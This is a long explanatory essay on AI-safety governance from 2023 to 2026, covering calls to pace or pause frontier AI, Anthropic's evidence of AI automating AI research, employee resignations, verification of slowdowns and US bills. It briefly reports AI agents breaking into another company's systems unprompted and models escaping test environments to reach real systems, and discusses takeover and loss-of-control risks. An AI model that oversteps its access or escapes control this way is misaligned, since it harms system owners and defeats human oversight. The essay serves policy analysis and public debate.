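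Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed. So did people with very different politics, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures. The institute's announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names no current head of a leading AI company among the signers.

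Russell described the proposal as only a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". That description is fair if developers can meet the conditions. Like the Wingspread group in 1998, the signers put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. But they did not say who would decide that a consensus existed, and researchers have disagreed about these dangers for so long that one might never form, which would make the ban permanent. The ban would also apply to a level of ability, which a developer can measure reliably only after training the model, so an enforceable law would need a limit that takes effect earlier.

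A poll the institute released with the statement found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, while 5% supported the existing, largely unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support his conclusion, because someone can want strict rules and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

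### Anthropic's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The next request came from Anthropic. On 4 June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark described how far Anthropic's model, Claude, had taken over the work of building new models. They argued that this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement before most institutions are ready for it. The table gives some of their measurements.

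| Measurement | Earlier | 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code merged into the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | More than 80% in May | Treats every line as equally important |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8 in the second quarter | Measures quantity, not quality |
| Speed-up Claude achieved in code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April | People set the goal, and the result depends on how slow the original code was |
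| How often Claude's next research step beat the researcher's | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April | Covers only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

For comparison, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training code four times faster.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed their own experiments and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

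Scientific American covered the warning under the headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Favaro and Clark gave several reasons for doubt themselves. In 127 cases where the researcher had already made a good choice, another copy of Claude judged Claude's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. The median estimate in a poll of 130 research employees was that the newest model quadrupled their output, but Favaro and Clark thought the true gain was lower because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Most of the data is internal, so outsiders cannot check it.

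Faster coding also does not speed up research by the same factor. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/16, or 9/16, of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic had already run into it, because its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

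Favaro and Clark replied that great new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at that kind of work. They expected AI to do most of the development while people still chose the directions, and thought full recursive self-improvement was plausible after that. They have strong evidence that AI speeds up engineering, but weaker evidence that a system could run a whole research programme. Doubt about whether AI can think originally has shrunk since June, as AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, though deciding which experiments are worth running is a different skill.

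They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, but did not ask anyone to stop. They expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described this as a call for an industry-wide pause, which goes further than what they wrote. She also noted that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

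### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*.

It opens with a claim almost anyone could accept, that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" but that this is not guaranteed. The signers do not describe the alternative or use the word "extinction", which appeared in a 2023 statement signed by Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei.

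The signers' main factual claim is that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control. The signers give no date or probability, but many of them do this research for a living, so their view of how close it is to automation is better evidence than most outsiders' forecasts.

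They also argue that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. The words "may" and "option" limit what a signer has to believe. They then apply the race argument to countries as well as companies, and observe that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier.

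The signers ask the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The request is for tools, so granting it would not slow anything down. The tools would apply only to AI development carried out by AI systems, not to most other uses of AI, such as hospitals adopting existing models. The statement also mentions building on work already under way to monitor new models, which connects the request to the testing that Trump's June order had set up. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the statement, read this as a pitch to the White House.

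People with different views could therefore sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. His colleague Leo Gao thought survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signer promised to fight any permanent pause.

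### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signers in an early count, 1,224 a day after publication, and later more than 1,300. Andrew Trask compared the names on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduced his figures.

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
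| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

The shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date and the totals include sales staff, lawyers and others who do not build models. The figures also don't show why the other 96% did not sign. Some may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the text. Half of the signers in the table worked for Anthropic, so the statement does not represent the industry evenly.

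The senior signatories are more impressive than the percentages. They included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, although none of Meta's leaders had signed the extinction statement three years earlier. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future".

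### The complaint that it understates the danger

Nate Soares of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, was glad the statement existed but thought it far from candid. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or at least a 90% chance. He argued that if engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, officials would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the commutes it might allow.

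Soares thought the phrase "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous. A politician could take it to mean models that sometimes break out of a test environment, while a signer might mean machines that replace humanity. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain a self-improving superintelligence. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

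Mowshowitz preferred that wording too, but expected the word "stop" to deter many people from signing. He defended the ambiguity because people can agree on the next step without agreeing about how bad things might get. He considered security measures necessary, even if not sufficient.

Soares has a good case about the danger missing from the employees' statement. They left out the most frightening reason for their request, a danger that the signers of the 2023 statement had named, though those signers requested nothing. Officials who read only the employees' text might reasonably treat pacing tools as a minor research project. Tim Fist, another commentator Mowshowitz discussed, pointed out that the employees' statement also lacks the evidence that might convince lawmakers and doesn't describe what an intervention would involve.

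### The September calls and Trump's refusal

On 12 September Amodei went further than the statement he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The July break-in had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He gave no calculation for that range, so it is a well-informed warning rather than a measured forecast.

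Andrew Ng had asked in 2023 what a six-month pause would add. Amodei agreed that it would have added little then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He argued that current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so researchers could use an extra year or two to make later models much safer.

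His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances without checks.
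3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Musk also agreed, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the idea. These companies compete for the same customers and staff, and their leaders had never before agreed so openly that the race was too fast. None of the companies announced that it would stop training a particular model.

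Trump rejected the idea the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He accepted that the government could "put guardrails" on AI, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who raised "things that won't happen". His main reason was China. He said the United States was ahead and he wanted it to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". On 14 September he called the executives' concerns "a hoax" in a phone call to Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference. Huang, who also considers the risks overblown, runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which would probably sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

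Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the terms were to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord resembles Amodei's first step but omits the other two. It may have some effect, because a White House group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

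### Self-interest, permission and China

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought Amodei's call looked like regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to hold back its rivals. Critics had already dismissed the employees' statement as a bid for profit. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes both Sacks and Trump, whose objections conflict. Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", whereas Sacks expected such rules to protect the leading companies.

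Whether pacing would protect the leading developers depends on its design. A limit on how fast every developer may improve its models would keep the leader in front, while a limit on only the most advanced models would let smaller rivals catch up. Amodei gave Sacks's suspicion some support by writing that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The employees' statement left the design open. It would not have required anyone to get a licence, so it is a poor example of regulatory capture, though rules that grow out of it could still favour the leaders.

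Sacks also asked why companies frightened of their own unreleased models did not hold them back. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he wrote. He added that they had a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

In June, Favaro and Clark had considered a pause by one company. They thought it could begin immediately but would achieve much less, because a different company would take the lead. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may violate antitrust law, so Amodei asked Washington for a waiver. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and one of the July signers, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government became involved. Despite the antitrust risk, Sacks's objection still has force against executives, who control their own budgets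 and release dates. A company can move staff from improving models to making them safe, or admit outside evaluators, without anyone's help. The objection applies less to ordinary employees, who cannot decide when their company releases a model.

Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, were more worried that China would carry on while the United States slowed down. The July signers had acknowledged this danger, which is why they asked for an international effort. Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, because the two could persuade most other countries to follow. The signers therefore did not ignore China, but anyone who expects China to sign an agreement and cheat will still want to know how the cheating would be detected.

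### How to verify a slowdown

Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, because it uses general-purpose chips in buildings that look like any other data centre. They thought inspection had worked for other complex technologies, citing the American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but governments had needed decades to develop the equipment and build trust.

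Inspectors would first have to locate the chips using sales records, customs data and electricity use. They could then compare how much computation the chips can perform with how much the owner reports. A computing cluster that can perform 10^20 operations a second, the size that President Biden's 2023 order required owners to report, performs about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days at full speed. If the owner's records account for only 80% of that, the missing fifth is about 5 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the estimated computation for training GPT-4. The chips may have been idle for that part of the time, but the owner would have to prove it.

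Next, the inspectors would check whether the records are true. Research from MIRI that Mowshowitz mentions suggests one method. If a developer reports enough detail, someone else can repeat a piece of its computation and get the same numbers, down to the last bit. Without exact agreement, a cheating developer could blame a mismatch on rounding. Inspectors would only need to repeat a sample. If 1% of the records were false and they tested 300 randomly chosen pieces, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. This method would not find chips that the owner never declared.

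Limiting automated research is harder than limiting a training run, because the same model on the same chips can either answer customers' questions or design a better model. To tell which it is doing, an inspector has to see what the agents are working on, and that means seeing the company's most valuable secrets. Evaluators based inside the company could do this, and Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. The comparison holds for companies under one government's authority, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to let the other's inspectors work in its laboratories.

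The participants would also have to decide what triggers a slowdown, what ends it and who settles disputes, and they would have to detect cheating quickly. In the example of the two laboratories, the agreement failed once cheating took more than six months to detect. If AI research becomes largely automated, a hidden lead of even a few months might be impossible to close. These difficulties are the best argument for the employees' limited request, because such a system has to be built before it is needed.

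### What China's officials have said

President Xi Jinping visited the United States in late September. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that during the visit the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline lets one government warn the other after an accident, but it involves no inspections and does not limit AI development. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at the summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

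On 3 November China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled in English *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

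The essay weakens the claim that China's leadership does not take the danger seriously, since the party controls the journal. It is much weaker evidence about what China would agree to, because Chinese officials can use the same warning to justify tighter control at home, and accepting foreign inspectors would be a far bigger step than publishing an article. American officials could test China's intentions with a small proposal, such as the ban on using AI to develop biological weapons that Amodei wanted governments to start with.

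### Three proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, five days before the employees' statement, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. By 4 December there were two stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter *Transformer*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

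| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Condition for release** | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Models must meet government safety standards |
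| **Limits on the speed of development** | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what the July signers had in mind. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now tests models under voluntary agreements, order companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders.

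Amodei proposed something similar in his November essay. He wanted legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he said authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In June his company had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause and expected to join one that it could verify. A pause might become feasible once inspection works, but calling it "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with wanting the option.

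Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Favaro and Clark reported that the length of task AI can complete by itself was doubling about every four months. If that continued for 18 months, the tasks would become about 23 times longer, so the rules would apply to very different systems from those officials had in mind when they drafted them.

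None of the three proposals had become law by 4 December. Unlike the framework the White House published in March, none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican backer, Maloy. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

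## Staying inside the companies or leaving, 2024 to 2026

The employees who asked in July 2026 for ways to slow AI development were building it themselves. Researchers who share their fears disagree about whether to work for AI companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees left in 2021 to found Anthropic, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Their new company had a safety team before it had a product, but it also joined the race and became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

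### The arguments on each side

People who stay argue that safety researchers need access to the strongest models. Some faults, such as deceiving a supervisor, are hard to study in weak systems, and companies rarely show outsiders their training methods or unreleased models. Those who stay also think a careful leading company can raise standards at other companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety". Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published rules for handling dangerous capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months, and California later made such documents compulsory. But the British government was also asking companies for them before the Bletchley summit, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

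People who favour leaving reply that skilled staff help a company build its next model sooner, and that respected safety researchers make it look trustworthy to customers, recruits and officials. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a careless company leads and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company's presence also speeds up the race, and that adds six points, the risk is 16% with the careful company and 15% without it.

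Nobody can measure either effect, though Anthropic's influence on the race has clearly grown. In 2022 Anthropic used its first Claude model for safety research and did not release it. By 2026 the company was selling some of the most capable models in the world.

The argument for staying at the companies to have access to their models has become somewhat weaker. Outsiders can study open-weight models that are only months behind the best ones, and in September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to its staff's. But few people will get that access, and the open-weight models, being less advanced, may lack the faults that matter most.

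### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signers warned of dangers from misinformation to human extinction, and argued that companies did not have to disclose much of what they knew about these risks. They wrote that without effective government oversight of the companies, few people besides current and former employees can "hold them accountable to the public", as quoted in Digital Trends' *AI researchers warn of ‘human extinction’ threat without further oversight*. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but much of what worried the signers was legal.

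They asked the companies for four commitments:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and do not punish critics by withholding money they have earned.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise concerns in public if they protect trade secrets.
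4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first request came from recent experience at OpenAI. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had required departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred people from disclosing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, had refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

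In response to the letter, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its existing channels for complaints. California's 2025 law protects staff who report serious dangers to officials or managers, but it does not cover the public disclosures in the fourth request. That request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The letter did not tell anyone to resign, and its proposals would make staying more useful, since an employee who can speak freely is a better check on an employer than one who has to quit before speaking.

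### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy contained the most explicit promise by a leading developer to stop. Anthropic borrowed the idea of graded containment levels from biology laboratories. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 covered models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of working autonomously.

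Each level had its own security and safeguard requirements. Anthropic would test its models regularly during training, including whenever effective computation had grown fourfold. If a model reached a level that required safeguards the company did not yet have, it had to pause training of more powerful models until they were in place. It had to do so even if competitors kept going, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being close to causing a global catastrophe.

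In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. It argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry, making the industry less safe, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). It also said that testing could not always show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had not followed with rules for everyone. The new policy requires regular risk reports and published safety goals. TIME reported that it also keeps a weaker promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders think both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

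Anthropic could have made the race argument just as easily in 2023, when it made the original promise. It had hoped then that other companies would adopt similar limits, and by 2026 it had less reason to expect this. Withdrawing a promise openly is also more honest than breaking it later. But a promise to stop regardless of rivals is most valuable when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one as its models were becoming more dangerous and more profitable. The new condition is easier to escape, because the company's own leaders judge whether Anthropic is ahead and how large the risk is.

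OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and resumed under tighter controls, The Straits Times reported. The pause shows that a developer can stop without waiting for an international agreement, but it was too short to show whether a company would give up its competitive position.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR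 News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

Coxon thought Anthropic understood the stakes, and he did not accuse it of faking its concern. In his view, the company felt it had to develop the technology first because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, wrote that Coxon considered the safety work real but inadequate given the pressure on it, and thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

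Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, a personal estimate with no published calculation behind it. He considered the risk from current models low. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That admission is stronger evidence than his estimate, because he leads the work and had little to gain by saying so shortly before his employer sold shares to the public.

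Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, and their jobs may partly explain why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Coxon worked on pretraining, so his departure slightly reduced the effort to make models more powerful. Hubinger worked on alignment, so his departure would have reduced the effort to control them. Someone could therefore consistently advise Coxon to leave and Hubinger to stay.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and grew further when company heads called for a slowdown. Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after the resignation, but he gave other reasons for writing it, including the July break-in, so the timing does not show that Coxon prompted it.

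According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson had unusually direct knowledge of how the company described its risks, but a general complaint about culture is harder for outsiders to check than a claim about a particular test or release.

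### Bengio's appeal

On 8 October, Bengio (2026) addressed *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admitted that he had minimised warnings about AI for years because he needed to believe that his life's work could do no harm. He suspected that researchers at the leading companies were making the same mistake. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own part of it safe.

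Bengio thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of shipping the next model. He rejected the claims that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement before China and that each company must get there before the others, arguing that no country or company was prepared to build such AI safely. He conceded that employees had far more information and resources than outsiders, and said he was not judging those who stayed.

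Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal that is trying to build AI that does not deceive people and obeys their safety instructions. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore has an interest in persuading people to leave the companies, and he is open about it. Researchers who leave can continue safety work at LawZero, which answers a practical objection to leaving. LawZero cannot match the leading companies' computing power, so it is better suited to research into new designs than to studying the largest existing models.

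A few resignations will not noticeably slow companies with thousands of employees. In the 1980s Martin Moore expected worse engineers to replace those who refused military work, and the same could happen at AI companies. A large group of specialists who left together would be much harder to replace, but the autumn's departures were individual decisions. Their influence so far has come mainly from publicity, as with Hinton's departure from Google in 2023.

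### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The signers conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject the company's attempt to gain power.

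*AISN #86*, a newsletter from the same centre, reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Nate Soares of MIRI, Max Tegmark, Gary Marcus and Thomas Dietterich, a member of the unworried AAAI panel of 2009. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company built around open models, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The list of prominent signers does not include Hinton or Bengio.

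Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, told Constantin that this coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" (*‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026). They could sign together because the statement proposes no pause, law or other remedy. Verdon and Soares, for example, can both distrust a powerful Anthropic while wanting opposite AI policies. The signatures therefore show wide distrust of the company's claims, but they do not show that the signatories agree its models are more dangerous than its rivals' models.

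The charges vary in strength. Anthropic does both warn about recursive self-improvement and pursue it. It did weaken its pledge, though "quietly" is unfair, since it announced and explained the change. The charge about regulation rests partly on a draft federal bill that leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) called the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the company had drafted the bill for a few congressional offices and that it left out some of what Anthropic wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

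On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. The company's spokesperson told Nolan that it remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and people at the centre. The statement responded to critics in general and did not address the pause commitment. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, and its shares rose 17% on the first day.

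### Conflicts of interest in both directions

One version of the conflict-of-interest charge is that warnings sell products. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Altman has called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". It also notes that Anthropic filed confidential papers for its share sale on 1 June, three days before it published its report on AI that builds AI. That report's figures on how much of the company's work Claude now does could both alarm regulators and impress investors.

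Another view is that AI companies' warnings lead to rules that hurt their rivals. David Sacks suspected that Anthropic wanted to suppress cheaper open models. Anthropic's record only partly supports his suspicion, because in 2025 the company endorsed California's SB 53, which burdens Anthropic and largely spares start-ups.

But Anthropic also has strong reasons to play down danger, or at least to keep building. Fortune reported that a filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. A long pause could leave Anthropic paying for computers it was not using to improve its models. Critics told NPR that being a public company would test its commitment to safety (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change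 that?*). Ordinary shareholders have almost no control because the founders and a trust hold most of the voting power, so the pressure may come more from the spending commitments and from competitors than from shareholder votes.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of its motives, because a company selling shares can be sued for hiding a serious risk. Amodei's own record is more informative, since he co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, years before he had a company to promote. The paper suggests that he was sincere then, but it does not guarantee that he will put safety ahead of the company now.

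The table sets out evidence that could separate a sincere warning from a self-interested one.

| Question | Expected if the company means it | Expected if it mainly wants an advantage | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give up money when rivals do not? | Yes, even without publicity | Only when good publicity repays the cost | Refused the Pentagon's terms, but dropped its pause pledge |
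| Does its lobbying match its public warnings? | Yes | It asks for weaker rules in private | The leaked bill left out some of its public proposals |
| Whom would its preferred rules burden most? | The leading developers, itself included | Smaller rivals | SB 53 falls mainly on large developers |
| What does it do if evaluators find an unacceptable risk? | Delays the model | Disputes the finding or releases anyway | Permanent outside access is too new to tell |

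Anthropic said in court that the government's response to the Pentagon dispute would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Fudan University's analysts still saw the company's limits on military work as part of its brand. Both can be true, since a reputation for principle may bring in other customers. Cimino gave an innocent explanation for the gap in the leaked bill, saying that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to turn into legal language. Later drafts will show whether the company adds them.

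A long delay after a critical report from evaluators would be the clearest sign of a company's sincerity, especially if competitors kept releasing models. The report would be poor advertising, and the delay would give rivals an advantage. Outsiders would also need to know when the company went ahead despite evaluators' serious concerns, because a company can publicise a single delay and keep quiet about the times it did not wait.

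## What the cases share and how far the statements changed policy

Most of the warnings in these ten disputes did not lead to a lasting legal rule. The delays in the table run from the main request to the first official response.

| Dispute | Request | Who asked | Main counter-argument | First official response and delay | Binding result | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
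| Military AI and missile defence, 1984–86 | Keep computers out of critical war decisions; refuse SDI money | Computer scientists and physicists, mostly outside the programmes | Better design would work, and an imperfect shield still deters | SDI office endorsed a report calling the software feasible, about 8 months after Parnas resigned | None | Reagan's shield never built |
| Long-term risks, 2000–17 | Give up some research (2000); fund safety research (2015) | Leading technologists and AI researchers | The danger is distant | White House reports, 21 months after the 2015 letter | None | Voluntary principles without enforcement |
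| Autonomous weapons, from 2015 | An international ban | AI researchers and company founders | Lawful machines could spare civilians; a ban is unenforceable | UN talks became formal after about 17 months | None | Talks run to 2028; armies use the weapons |
| Facial recognition, from 2018 | No sales to police until there are laws | Academic auditors and company researchers | The tests were flawed; possible misuse does not justify a ban | San Francisco's ban, 6 weeks after the researchers' letter | City bans; EU limits on live scanning | Some bans remain, but police use is growing |
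| Pause letter and extinction statement, 2023 | A six-month pause; then priority for extinction risk | Researchers, joined in the second text by heads of leading AI companies | Delay costs benefits, and rivals would not stop | Senate hearing after 7 weeks | Reporting duty in Biden's order, revoked in January 2025 | No pause |
| EU AI Act, 2023 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Academics and policy researchers | Rules would drive innovation abroad | Parliament's draft after 2 months | Duties since August 2025 | In force; high-risk rules delayed |
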